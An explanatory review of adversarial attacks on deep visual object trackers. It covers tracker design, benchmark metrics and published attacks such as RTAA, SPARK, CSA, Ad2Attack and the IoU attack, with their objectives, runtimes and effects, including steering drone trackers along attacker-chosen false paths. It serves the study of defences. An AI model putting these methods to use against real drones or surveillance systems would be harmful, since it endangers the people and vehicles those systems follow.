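# Adversarial attacks on visual object trackers and reconstruction-based defences

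## What does a visual tracker do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A visual object tracker is a program that follows one chosen object through a video. Someone draws a box around the target, such as a person, car or boat, in the first frame, and the tracker reports a box around it in every later frame. The first box is the only information given about the target, which may belong to a class absent from the training data. The target may also turn, shrink, pass behind a tree or cross paths with a lookalike. Trackers are used in surveillance, robotics, autonomous driving and sports analysis, and in drones that follow a person or vehicle without a pilot.

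Modern trackers are deep neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial attacks: small, deliberate changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that can drastically change the network's output. In tracking, an attack makes the box drift off the target or take the wrong size. One family of defences leaves the tracker unchanged and reconstructs each frame before the tracker receives it, to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the rest of the image.

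### One frame through a Siamese tracker

Most published attacks target Siamese trackers, according to Jia, Li and colleagues in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*. These trackers are called Siamese because they pass two images through the same network and compare the outputs. Attacks are usually tested on SiamRPN++, which Li, Wu and colleagues introduced in *SiamRPN++* (2018).

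SiamRPN++ crops the area around the target in the first frame and scales it to 127 by 127 pixels. This crop, the template, stays the same for the rest of the video. In each new frame, the tracker takes a larger crop, the search region, around the position it last reported and scales it to 255 by 255 pixels. Anything outside the search region cannot affect the tracker's output for that frame.

Both crops then go through ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to label photographs. It outputs a grid of features, where each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. Early layers mostly respond to colour and shape, and later ones to something closer to meaning. The template's grid has 15 by 15 cells, and SiamRPN++ keeps the central 7 by 7.

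Now comes the matching. The tracker slides the small template grid across the larger search grid, and at every position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds them up. In its simplest form this is

f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b,

where z is the template, x the search region, φ the shared network, ∗ the sliding comparison (cross-correlation) and b a constant. A high value means that this part of the search region resembles the template. SiamRPN++ makes the comparison separately for each of 256 feature channels, so it obtains 256 similarity maps where older designs had one. Some of those channels turned out to have recognisable roles: Li and colleagues found one that responded strongly to cars, another to persons and a third to faces.

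Two small output branches turn the similarity maps into a box. The first produces the classification map, which holds a target score and a background score for every position and for each of five preset box shapes. The second produces the regression map, with four numbers for each of those candidates: two that shift the centre of the box and two that correct its width and height. The tracker picks the candidate with the best score, applies its four corrections and reports the result. (SiamRPN++ actually does this at three depths of the network and blends the three answers with learned weights.)

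The tracker centres its next search region on the box it just reported, so a single error can grow. Suppose the search region is 200 pixels wide in the original frame, so that it includes targets up to 100 pixels to either side of the last reported centre. If the tracker reports a box 40 pixels too far to the left, the next crop shifts by the same amount, and a target moving right has 60 pixels of room instead of 100. After two more such errors, even a motionless target is outside the crop, and the tracker can only choose the best match among other things. Errors in size also carry over to the next frame, because the crop scales with the last box.

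The tracker can still recover from one bad frame if the target remains inside the crop and the next frame is clean, because the template has not changed.

The loop can also lead the network to learn a shortcut during training, because the target is always near the middle of the crop when tracking works. When Li and colleagues trained with targets placed exactly in the centre, the network learned to favour the centre whatever the picture contained, and its score on one benchmark fell sharply. Shifting the training targets at random by up to 64 pixels fixed the problem.

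### Transformers, memories and drones

Newer trackers use transformers to merge several of these steps. A transformer relies on attention, an operation in which each patch of an image draws information from other patches in proportion to how well they match. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes how the design changed. TransT, the first transformer tracker, kept the Siamese outline of two feature-extracting streams followed by classification and regression outputs, but replaced the sliding comparison with attention. MixFormer and OSTrack process the template and search region together in one network, so the same layers extract features and compare them. ROMTrack also carries over features from the previous frame to keep up with a target that changes shape. MixFormer and ROMTrack predict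 the box directly, without a list of scored candidates, so they lack the outputs that many older attacks were designed to corrupt.

The latest generation of trackers builds on Segment Anything (SAM), a family of general models from Meta that outline objects in images and video. Čížek, Straka and colleagues report in *SAM3RL* (2026) that 92% of the trackers submitted to the field's main challenge in 2026 came from this family. SAM 2 keeps a memory of seven frames, the first one and the six most recent, and uses it for each new prediction. This design still has the feedback loop, because a wrong prediction can enter the memory and affect where the tracker later places the target (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *PARMA*, 2026).

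On a drone, the tracker's box also steers the aircraft, which changes what the camera sees next. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common control scheme in follow-me drones. The drone turns, slides sideways or changes altitude to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and it flies forward or backward to keep the box the same size. It therefore uses box size as a proxy for distance. If a person appears 100 pixels tall at 10 metres and the box then shrinks to 80 pixels, the simplest explanation is that the person is now 12.5 metres away, so the drone flies closer. It does the same if the person has not moved but the tracker has drawn the box too small, an error that an attacker can cause deliberately.

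### Precision, success and overlap

A tracker can be wrong about where the target is or about how large it is, and researchers use separate scores for the two.

*Precision* measures how accurately the tracker locates the target. It is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box, (x̂, ŷ), is at most 20 pixels from the centre of the true box, (x, y). The distance between them is √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²).

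*Intersection over union*, or IoU, accounts for both position and size. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover between them. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0, when the boxes do not overlap, to 1, when they match exactly.

*Success* is the share of frames whose IoU exceeds a threshold. Since any single threshold would be arbitrary, researchers usually average success over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average equals the area under the curve of success against threshold, so many papers call it AUC.

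Take a video of five frames:

| Frame | Centre error (pixels) | Within 20 pixels? | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | yes | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | yes | 0.7 |
| 3 | 15 | yes | 0.6 |
| 4 | 31 | no | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60 | no | 0 |

Three of the five frames are within 20 pixels, so precision is 60%. Success at a threshold of 0.5 is also 60%. Averaged over all thresholds, success is 0.46, which equals the mean of the five IoUs because a frame with an IoU of 0.8 passes every threshold below 0.8 and so adds 0.8 to the total. In practice, software checks a finite list of thresholds. With the 21 evenly spaced thresholds that Wang and colleagues use, average success for the same five frames is 0.44.

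Such conventions can change a tracker's score by more than a point. On an extension of the LaSOT benchmark, Wang and colleagues' tracker scored 63.3 under the official rule and 64.9 under a more permissive rule about which frames count. When they re-ran five published trackers on LaSOT itself, four scored 0.3 to 0.7 points below their published results, for reasons they could not fully explain. A one-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one tracker is more accurate than the other.

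Precision ignores the size of the predicted box, so it can miss the effect of an attack that changes only the size. If the box has the right centre but half the true width and height, the centre error is zero and precision is perfect, while the IoU is only 0.25. A follow-me drone would take the target to be twice as far away as it is. The 20-pixel limit is also lenient for small targets, which are common in drone footage. For a car 12 pixels wide, a box of the same size could be 18 pixels to one side, without overlapping the car, and still count as a hit.

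The main score in the VOT challenges, a yearly competition since 2013, is *expected average overlap* (EAO). It estimates the average IoU a tracker would reach on a short video of typical length, counting frames after it has lost the target as zero. EAO combines two measures that VOT also reports separately: accuracy, the average IoU while the tracker is on the target, and robustness, how well it avoids losing the target. Both are needed because a tracker can do better on one and worse on the other. On the 2018 videos, SiamRPN++ drew better boxes than the challenge winner, MFT (accuracy 0.600 against 0.505), but lost the target more often (robustness 0.234 against 0.140, where lower is better). Its EAO was higher, at 0.414 against 0.385.

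Robustness scores in older papers need care because lower VOT scores were better until 2019, while higher scores have been better since 2020. Until 2019, the VOT software counted a failure when the box and target no longer overlapped, then restarted the tracker a few frames later. Robustness was the failure rate. Restarts happened at different moments for different trackers, so competitors were not tested on the same stretches of video, and a failure just before an easy passage hurt the score less than one just before a hard passage. In 2020 the organisers switched to fixed starting points spread through each video. The tracker now runs from each point without a restart, and robustness is the share of frames it gets through before it loses the target.

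### The benchmarks

Studies of attacks and defences repeatedly use the same few video collections. The table gives their sizes and the scores of SiamRPN++ on unaltered video. The drone scores are from Jia and colleagues, the VOT2018 score and LaSOT success score are from Li and colleagues, and the rest are from *LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defence that rebuilds frames.

| Benchmark | Videos | Content | SiamRPN++ without attack |
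|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 100 | Mostly short clips of everyday scenes | Precision 91.4% |
| UAV123 | 123, averaging 915 frames | Filmed from drones | Precision 79.0%, success 59.7% |
| UAVDT | 50 for single targets | Vehicles in traffic, from drones | Precision 82.1%, success 60.9% |
| UAVTrack112 | 112 | Filmed from drones | Precision 81.5%, success 63.0% |
| VOT2018 | 60 | Short, difficult clips | EAO 0.414 |
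| VOT2019 | 60 | Short, difficult clips | EAO 0.277 |
| LaSOT | 1,400, of which 280 for testing | Long videos, often 2,500 frames or more | Precision 48.8%, success 49.6% |

GOT-10k is much larger, with about 10,000 videos of several hundred kinds of object, and the object classes in its test set do not occur in its training set. Researchers use it both to test trackers and for training. Jia and colleagues, for example, trained their defence on it.

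EAO scores from different years are not comparable, as the two VOT rows show. The newest editions, called VOTS, differ even more. They mix short and long videos with one or more targets, some of which leave the frame and return. Trackers must outline each target pixel by pixel, and a remote server scores the results. One variant delivers 20 frames per second whether or not the tracker is ready, and if the tracker is late, its previous output is used.

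Newer trackers score well above SiamRPN++. On LaSOT, SiamRPN++ had 49.6% success in 2018, while SAM3RL reached 78.4% and PARMA 77.2% in late 2026. On UAV123, Li and colleagues reported 61.3% for SiamRPN++, and PARMA reached 71.6%, with 92.6% precision. Most of the progress has been on long videos with similar-looking objects and targets that disappear, where SiamRPN++ had no good way to recover.

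Attacks on SiamRPN++ still matter because the most accurate trackers need a lot of computation. SAM3RL runs at 16 frames per second. PARMA ran at about seven (0.14 seconds per frame) on a data-centre graphics card in the runs that produced its results. SiamRPN++ ran at 40 on the small onboard computer in Jia and colleagues' drone tests. Trackers light enough to run on a drone have improved far less than the heavier ones. *Layer-Guided UAV Tracking* (2026) presents LGTrack, which averages 83.7% precision and 63.8% success over three drone benchmarks. Two of those are UAV123 and UAVDT, where SiamRPN++ scores only a few points lower. The comparison is rough because the third benchmark is a different one, but it suggests that a drone in 2026 may carry a tracker not vastly more accurate than SiamRPN++, which dates from 2018.

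### Adding an attacker

These collections test trackers on natural difficulties, such as blur, poor light and obstruction, and none was built to measure attacks. Researchers therefore add the attack themselves. They run the tracker on a benchmark's original frames, then on altered ones, and compare the scores. The comparison means little without stating what the attacker was allowed to know and change.

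In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the tracker's internal weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would move the output. The attacker can then pick the most damaging changes directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can't compute gradients from the target system. They either try changes and watch how the reported box responds, or compute the attack on a different tracker and hope it also works on the target. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker can get white-box access by buying the same model of drone and reverse-engineering its tracker.

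The *budget*, usually written ε, limits how much the attacker may change. Most often it caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Each change is small, but the attacker may adjust every value at once, and a search region of 255 by 255 pixels with three colours has 195,075 values. A printed pattern in front of the camera has different limits. Its colours can be as strong as the printer allows, but it covers only part of the scene.

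Papers differ in all these settings and in smaller details, such as how researchers implement attacks published by others. To make results easier to compare, Chen and colleagues released robustOT, a public package with their evaluation code, a trained copy of their defence and instructions for setting up the tests. They tested four attacks on two versions of SiamRPN++, mainly on the OTB100, VOT2019 and UAV123 datasets, and reported averages over three runs.

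One case in which two papers overlap suggests that a shared test would be useful. Chen and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both ran the SPARK attack against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on UAV123. Without the attack, their precision figures were nearly identical, at 79.5% and 79.0%. Under attack, Chen and colleagues measured 40.8% and Jia and colleagues 57.8%, although the tracker, videos and attack were nominally the same. That 17-point gap is larger than many of the differences between rival defences, so the safest comparisons are between numbers from the same paper.

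## How do small pixel changes make a tracker lose its target?

No single pixel has to change much for a tracker to lose its target, because thousands of tiny changes can all push the output in the same direction. Take a much simplified tracker that scores each position as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀.

Suppose that in one frame the target scores 5.0 and a lookalike beside it scores 4.2, so the tracker picks the target. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.1 does the most damage by lowering inputs with positive weights and raising inputs with negative weights, because every shift then reduces the target's score. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, each shift lowers the score by about 0.001, so 1,000 shifts lower it by 1.0, to 4.0. If the lookalike still scores 4.2, the tracker picks the lookalike and centres its next crop there.

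Random noise of the same strength would typically change the score by only about 0.03, because about half the shifts would raise it and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel. Real trackers also respond much less to random noise than to calculated perturbations. *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that random noise lowered SiamRPN++'s average success on OTB100 from 69.5% to 66.7%, while calculated perturbations of the same strength lowered it to 3.8%.

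In the toy tracker, the weights are the gradient, so the attacker can use them to work out which way to push each input. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction of one large step soon becomes wrong. Most attacks therefore take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The one-step attack, FGSM, lowered the tracker's precision on OTB100 by 4.5 points, while its repeated version, BIM, lowered it by 27.0 points.

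A tracker can recover from one bad frame, so attackers usually alter every frame. Many reuse part of the previous perturbation to save work. The six main attacks described here date from 2018 to 2022 and are the field's standard tests for defences, though stronger ones are now known.

### RTAA: training in reverse

RTAA, an attack from *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020), uses the loss function from the tracker's training. This function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and developers adjust the network's weights during training to reduce the loss. RTAA instead adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, leaving the weights unchanged.

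The attack computes the loss twice for each candidate box, with correct answers and with false ones, and takes the difference:

L = Σ [L_c(correct) − L_c(reversed)] + λ [L_r(correct) − L_r(shifted)].

Here L_c is the classification loss, L_r is the loss for the box's position and size, and λ sets the balance between them. The reversed labels swap target and background. The shifted boxes are moved by a random offset, and their width and height are scaled by a random factor. As L rises, the outputs fit the correct answers worse and the false ones better.

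Each step changes the search region x by

x ← x + (ε/M) · sign(∂L/∂x),

where M is the number of steps. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, so every colour value moves by the same amount. With a budget of ε = 10 and ten steps, each step moves a value by one level on the scale from 0 to 255. (The paper describes this as minimising L, but its update formula increases it.)

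The attacker has no human labels for a live video, so RTAA derives the "correct" answers from the box the tracker reported in the previous frame. Once the tracker has drifted, RTAA therefore keeps pushing it away from its latest position, regardless of where the target is.

RTAA starts its attack on each new frame by adding the perturbation from the last one. In the 2020 tests on DaSiamRPN, an older tracker related to SiamRPN++, reusing the perturbation made the attack more effective. Attacking only the box branch did more harm than attacking only the classification branch, and attacking both did the most. The full attack reduced DaSiamRPN's average success on OTB100 from 65.5% to 5.0%.

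### SPARK: small additions to an old perturbation

SPARK's objective is close to the toy example. It subtracts the best score of any candidate that does not overlap the tracker's original choice from the score of that choice:

f = score(original choice) − highest score(non-overlapping candidates).

In the toy example, f falls from 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8 to 4.0 − 4.2 = −0.2. Once f is negative, the tracker picks a box somewhere else.

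The attacker can also choose where the tracker goes. In this targeted version, the second term is the highest score among candidates centred on a position the attacker picks for each frame. These positions form a false path, which a drone that steers by the tracker's box could follow.

To save time, SPARK does not build a new perturbation for every frame. It keeps the old one, E, and looks for a small increment e to add:

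minimise f(xₜ + Eₜ₋₁ + eₜ) + λ‖Γ‖₂,₁, then set Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Γ is a table of the recent increments, and the penalty ‖Γ‖₂,₁ drives many of their values to zero. Neighbouring frames look similar, so the old perturbation is usually a good starting point and two gradient steps are enough. On every thirtieth frame, SPARK discards the accumulated sum and starts again with ten steps.

SPARK improves on BIM most against small networks. Guo and colleagues tried to steer SiamRPN++ along false paths on OTB100. When the tracker used AlexNet, a smaller network than ResNet-50, SPARK brought the box within 20 pixels of the chosen position in 74.6% of frames. BIM, with a similar number of steps, did so in 38.8% and changed the pixels more. Against ResNet-50 the gap was much smaller, at 23.8% to 17.1%. When the aim was only to make the ResNet-50 tracker lose the target, a version of BIM with momentum did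 slightly better than SPARK, with a loss of 31.9 points against 29.8, but it changed the pixels slightly more.

### CSA: a network that writes the perturbation

RTAA and SPARK both compute gradients while the video is running. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (CSA; Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) computes them only beforehand, to train a second neural network called a generator. The trained generator takes a clean search region and returns an altered one in a single pass. The attacker needs the tracker's weights to train the generator but not to use it.

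The generator learns from two attack losses. The cooling loss lowers the target's score relative to the background's:

L_cool = average of max(f₊ − f₋, −5),

where f₊ is the target score at a position and f₋ is the background score. The shrinking loss pushes down the two outputs that set the width and height of the box:

L_shrink = average of max(R_w, −5) + average of max(R_h, −5).

L_cool and L_shrink cover only the positions where the tracker detected the target in the clean crop. With the limit of −5, the generator gains nothing by pushing further, which would need larger and more visible changes. A third term, L₂, penalises the size of the perturbation, and the full loss is 0.1 L_cool + L_shrink + 500 L₂.

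Shrinking the box also shrinks the next search region, so a moving target leaves it sooner. The error carries over to later frames through the tracker's own predictions, even though CSA stores no perturbation.

On OTB100, CSA lowered SiamRPN++'s precision from 91.4% to 49.1% by changing only the search regions. The perturbation fell mostly on the target. When Yan and colleagues changed only the template, which takes one pass for a whole video, precision fell much less, to 71.3%, even though the tracker used the altered template in every frame. Changing both the template and the search regions lowered precision to 47.1%, slightly below the result for search regions alone.

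### Ad2Attack: hiding the change in a resized crop

*Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a generator designed for drone tracking, where targets are often small and computing power is limited. The generator shrinks the search region, which discards some detail, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network. Such networks usually fill in plausible detail, but this one is trained to fill in detail that misleads the tracker.

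The attack shrinks the crop more when the search region covers more of the frame. It halves the crop's width and height √(255 × Q) times, rounded down, where Q is the search region's share of the previous frame. If the region covers 2% of the frame, the formula gives 2.26, so the attack halves the crop twice, to a quarter of its original width and height. At 0.5%, it halves the crop only once, since a small target has less detail to lose.

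The training loss resembles CSA's but adds two aims. Its score-reversal part makes the target area look less like the target and also makes the background look less like background. Its box-drift part shrinks the box and moves its centre:

L_drift = 10 · average of max(R_w + R_h, −5) − average of min(R_x² + R_y², 10).

R_x and R_y are the tracker's corrections to the centre. The minus sign makes the loss fall as those corrections grow, until their squared length reaches 10.

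Fu and colleagues used SiamAPN, a Siamese tracker built for drones, to test whether the damage simply comes from lost detail. Its precision on UAVDT was 71.0% on the original video, 69.4% after ordinary shrinking and enlarging, and 42.2% under the full attack. Almost all of the loss therefore came from what the attack's network had learned to add.

Averaged over UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112, the attack had these effects:

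| Tracker | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Success, clean | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 78.4% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 35.4% |
| SiamAPN | 76.3% | 40.9% | 56.9% | 17.3% |

Fu and colleagues trained the attack on SiamRPN++, but it did more damage to SiamAPN. Of the seven trackers they compared, SiamRPN++ lost the smallest share of its precision. An attacker may therefore be able to train on a related tracker instead of the exact one a drone uses.

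### The IoU attack: trial and error

The IoU attack is the only one of these that uses no gradients at any stage. Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, assumed that the attacker sees nothing but the boxes the tracker reports. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the tracker on the clean frame and record its box.
2. Make a very noisy copy of the frame, on which the tracker's box is far off.
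3. Try several random changes to the current image that keep it equally far from the clean frame, and see which box the tracker reports for each.
4. Keep the change that gives the lowest overlap score, and move the image slightly towards the noisy copy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the overlap is low enough or the noise reaches its limit.

The overlap score compares each new box with two clean boxes:

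S = λ · IoU(new box, clean box in this frame) + (1 − λ) · IoU(new box, clean box in the previous frame).

The second part discourages boxes that stay where the target was in the previous frame. Like RTAA, the attack starts each new frame from the last perturbation, scaled by a constant. These two additions contribute only a little. On VOT2018, the full attack lowered SiamRPN++'s EAO from 0.413 to 0.129. EAO fell to 0.149 without the comparison to the previous frame, and to 0.134 without the carried-over perturbation.

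In the same test, the attacked tracker's boxes still fitted the target fairly well until the tracker jumped to something else. Its accuracy, the average overlap while it was on the target, fell only from 0.602 to 0.568, but the number of times it lost the target rose from 51 to 250. Random noise of the same strength led to 78 losses.

### TAP: corrupting the features

TAP works at an earlier stage of the network. It is a feature-level attack, which means that it distorts the grids of features from which the tracker later computes its scores and boxes. In its simplest form, an attack of this kind looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximises

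D = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²,

where φ(x) stands for the features of the clean search region and φ(x + δ) for those of the altered one.

SiamRPN++ finds its target by comparing the features φ(x) with those of the template, so a large enough distortion of φ(x) can corrupt both the classification map and the regression map. The attacker doesn't need to know how the output branches work. The drawback is that the distortion measure D increases with any change in the features, including changes that leave the best match in the same place.

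The One-shot attack combines both approaches, lowering the tracker's confidence and distorting its features while changing only the template. In the 2024 comparison by Jia and colleagues, it reduced SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 by 57.7 points, compared with 44.3 for CSA, 37.6 for Ad2Attack and 33.3 for SPARK.

### How much accuracy do the attacks take away?

Chen and colleagues ran four of the attacks against the same undefended copy of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The last column gives the OTB100 result from each attack's own paper, with RTAA's taken from the 2024 study.

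| Attack | UAV123 precision | VOT2019 EAO | OTB100 precision | OTB100 precision, attack's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.277 | 91.4% | 87.8–91.4% |
| RTAA | 41.2% | 0.080 | 32.7% | 3.3% |
| IoU attack | 70.5% | 0.153 | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| CSA | 46.5% | 0.089 | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| SPARK | 40.8% | 0.079 | 69.8% | 58.0% |

On UAV123, three of the attacks cut the tracker's precision by 33 to 39 points, or roughly half. The IoU attack cut it by only nine points because it works without gradients. The ranking of the attacks depends on the videos. SPARK did the most damage on UAV123 and VOT2019 but was much weaker than RTAA and CSA on OTB100.

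Frame rate may be one reason for such differences. Chen and colleagues also used NFS, a set of 100 videos available at 30 and 240 frames per second. At the higher rate the target moves less between frames, which makes tracking easier, and precision under RTAA, CSA and the IoU attack was 14 to 23 points higher than at the lower rate. Under SPARK, however, precision fell from 40.5% at 30 frames per second to 16.2% at 240. SPARK relies on neighbouring frames being similar, so a higher frame rate probably helps the attack more than it helps the tracker.

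A lighter network can also be more vulnerable. With MobileNetV2 instead of ResNet-50, SiamRPN++ had slightly higher precision on clean UAV123 video (80.3%), but the SPARK attack reduced it to 22.5%. This matters for drones, which often have to use small networks.

The last two columns of the table agree closely only for CSA. Its trained generator has been released, so anyone who uses it runs the same attack. The other three attacks search for a new perturbation in every frame, and their strength depends on settings and code. Papers can use the same name for attacks of quite different strength, as with the SPARK results on UAV123.

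RTAA is the extreme case. On UAV123, with the same budget of 10, SiamRPN++'s precision fell from 79.8% to 6.9% in the 2024 study, while Chen and colleagues measured 41.2% after the attack. Chen and colleagues used RTAA's released code for DaSiamRPN, and adapting it to another tracker may have weakened the attack, but neither paper explains the gap. A defence that performs well against the weaker version may not have been tested against RTAA at full strength.

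Even at full strength, RTAA does not always work immediately. The 2024 study counted a target as completely lost after five frames in a row with no overlap between the predicted and true boxes. On average, this happened after 34 frames on OTB100 and 87 on UAV123, or about one and three seconds at 30 frames per second. The delay suggests that errors build up through the tracker's feedback loop.

### Which attacks could run on live video?

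At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. An attack that takes longer must skip frames or delay the video. Chen and colleagues measured the times below on a workstation, except for Ad2Attack's, which Fu and colleagues measured on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer that a drone can carry.

| Attack | Time per frame | What the attacker needs while the video runs |
|---|---|---|
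| CSA | 4 ms | The search region |
| Ad2Attack | 14 ms | The search region and its size in the frame |
| SPARK | 76 ms | The search region, template, last box and tracker weights |
| RTAA | 215 ms | The search region, template, last box and tracker weights |
| IoU attack | 1,184 ms | The frame, the reported boxes and repeated runs on the same frame |

CSA and Ad2Attack are fast enough for live use. SPARK could process about 13 frames per second on that workstation, but Guo and colleagues measured 156 milliseconds per frame for ResNet-50, or about six frames per second. RTAA processes fewer than five. Faster hardware would speed up both, though an attacker who has to use the drone's own computer would have much less computing power than these tests used.

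The IoU attack is slow because it needs about 21 runs of SiamRPN++ for each frame, and at 16 milliseconds per run these alone would take a third of a second. A tracker in flight also processes each frame only once, so the attacker would have to make it process the same frame again or have a copy of the tracker to experiment on. Although the attack is black-box, it still assumes a good deal of control over the tracker.

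Guo and colleagues suggested speeding up SPARK to about 23 frames per second by computing the perturbation on the small AlexNet version of the tracker and applying it to the ResNet-50 version. This faster attack would hardly be worth running, because in their own results perturbations made for AlexNet reduced the ResNet-50 tracker's precision on OTB100 by only 2.0 points, compared with 78.9 points for the AlexNet tracker.

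The 2024 study was more effective with perturbations made for a different network. Its method keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values, whereas RTAA keeps only their signs. The method also adds perturbations from earlier frames, with decreasing weight. When Jia and colleagues made perturbations for AlexNet and applied them to the ResNet-50 tracker, the tracker's average success on UAV123 fell from 60.6% to 50.4%. With full access to the ResNet-50 tracker, they reduced it to 4.3%.

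They also found a faster attack for someone who does have the weights. They trained one fixed pattern on about 32,000 frames from 100 videos, then added it to every frame of new videos. This reduced SiamRPN++'s precision on UAV123 from 79.8% to 54.3%. The tracker ran at 74.7 frames per second, almost as fast as without an attack, compared with 1.7 under RTAA. The fixed pattern took longer to work, and the tracker completely lost the target after an average of 507 frames.

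An attacker can guess some of the other information more easily than the weights. Guo and colleagues ran SPARK against the AlexNet tracker without giving the attack the object the user had selected. Instead, an object detector picked the object nearest the centre of the first frame. Precision on OTB100 fell by 71.0 points, compared with 78.9 when the attack had the real template. In another test, the attack had no access to the tracker's reported boxes, so it followed the target with its own copy of the tracker, and precision fell by 67.7 points.

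All of these attacks also assume that someone can change the digital image between the camera and the tracker. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RTAA, SPARK and CSA altered the search region after the tracker had cropped it. On a real drone, this would require running hostile code inside the tracking software, and an operator watching the camera feed would see nothing unusual. An attacker who could only intercept the video stream would have to predict the next crop, alter the full frame there, and make sure the perturbation survives when the tracker rescales the crop to 255 by 255 pixels.

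## Are newer trackers harder to attack?

Some newer trackers lose little accuracy under the standard attacks, but often only because those attacks target components the trackers lack. RTAA and SPARK corrupt a list of scored candidate boxes, which several transformer trackers do not produce. Attacks that target components these trackers do have are usually far more damaging.

### Seven trackers and four attacks

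The broadest comparison is the 2024 reproducibility study, in which Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran RTAA, SPARK, CSA and the IoU attack against seven trackers. ROMTrack, TransT and MixFormer use transformers. SiamRPN (the predecessor of SiamRPN++) and DaSiamRPN are Siamese. DiMP and PrDiMP learn to separate the target from its background. The table shows average IoU on GOT-10k, and a dash means the attack needs something the tracker does not provide.

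| Tracker | No attack | CSA | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.597 | – | – |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.679 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 0.048 |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.625 | – | – |
| PrDiMP | 0.645 | – | 0.585 | – | – |
| DiMP | 0.602 | – | 0.549 | – | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.279 | 0.032 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.037 |

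Using a transformer does not by itself make a tracker harder to attack. TransT, the only transformer tracker here to which all four attacks can be applied, was no safer than the Siamese trackers. RTAA lowered its score by 93%, compared with 92% for SiamRPN, and SPARK lowered it by 81%, compared with 31% for SiamRPN.

The IoU attack allows the fairest comparison because it works on all seven trackers. It lowered TransT's score by 26%, ROMTrack's by 18%, MixFormer's by 10%, and DiMP's and PrDiMP's by about 9% each. MixFormer and ROMTrack still scored highest under this attack, but largely because their scores were higher to begin with. TransT scored below both DiMP and PrDiMP.

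Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also tested two transformer trackers on VOT2022, using versions that both outline the target and draw a box around it. Scored on its boxes, TransT-SEG had an EAO of 0.299 without an attack, 0.285 under CSA, 0.231 under the IoU attack, 0.058 under RTAA and 0.012 under SPARK. MixFormerM had an EAO of 0.303 without an attack, 0.308 under CSA and 0.246 under the IoU attack.

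MixFormerM's worst loss was 19% and TransT-SEG's was 96%, but these figures are not directly comparable because MixFormerM was not tested against SPARK or RTAA. Under the IoU attack, which was used on both trackers, the losses were similar, at 19% and 23%. When the researchers scored the outlines instead of the boxes, MixFormerM lost more than TransT-SEG (39% against 33%). MixFormerM draws its outlines with a second network, AlphaRefine, so those scores also depend on how well that network withstands the attack.

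### Why the strongest attacks were missing

MixFormer and ROMTrack do not use candidate boxes, so the formulas in RTAA and SPARK do not apply to them. However, an attacker who has the weights can still calculate how each pixel affects the predicted box, and only needs a different loss function. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024) presents a white-box attack based on bounding boxes and includes example videos in which the attack misleads a version of TransT.

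CSA's weak results are also limited evidence about transformers' robustness, because its perturbations transferred poorly even within the Siamese family. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used the released generator, which was trained to fool SiamRPN++. It severely degrades that tracker but lowered the GOT-10k score of the closely related SiamRPN by only 6%.

The remaining attack, the IoU attack, depends heavily on luck. On UAV123, it lowered ROMTrack's precision from 90.8% to 87.8% at the standard noise limit and to 86.3% at a limit 20% higher. The researchers limited the last stage of its search to ten steps to save time, but the attack still sometimes failed to finish a single video in 48 hours, then finished it in under two hours when restarted from different random noise. They concluded that the available attacks had not challenged MixFormer and ROMTrack enough, and called for new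 ones that use these trackers' own gradients.

### Does a larger perturbation do more damage?

In the same study, changing the perturbation budget, ε, made little difference. The researchers attacked TransT on UAV123 with five values of ε, from 2.55 to 40.8 on the 0 to 255 scale. SPARK did the same damage at all five. RTAA did less damage at the two smallest values, but its effect was constant from 10.2 upwards. The researchers suggest that both attacks become less sensitive to ε because they reuse perturbations from earlier frames.

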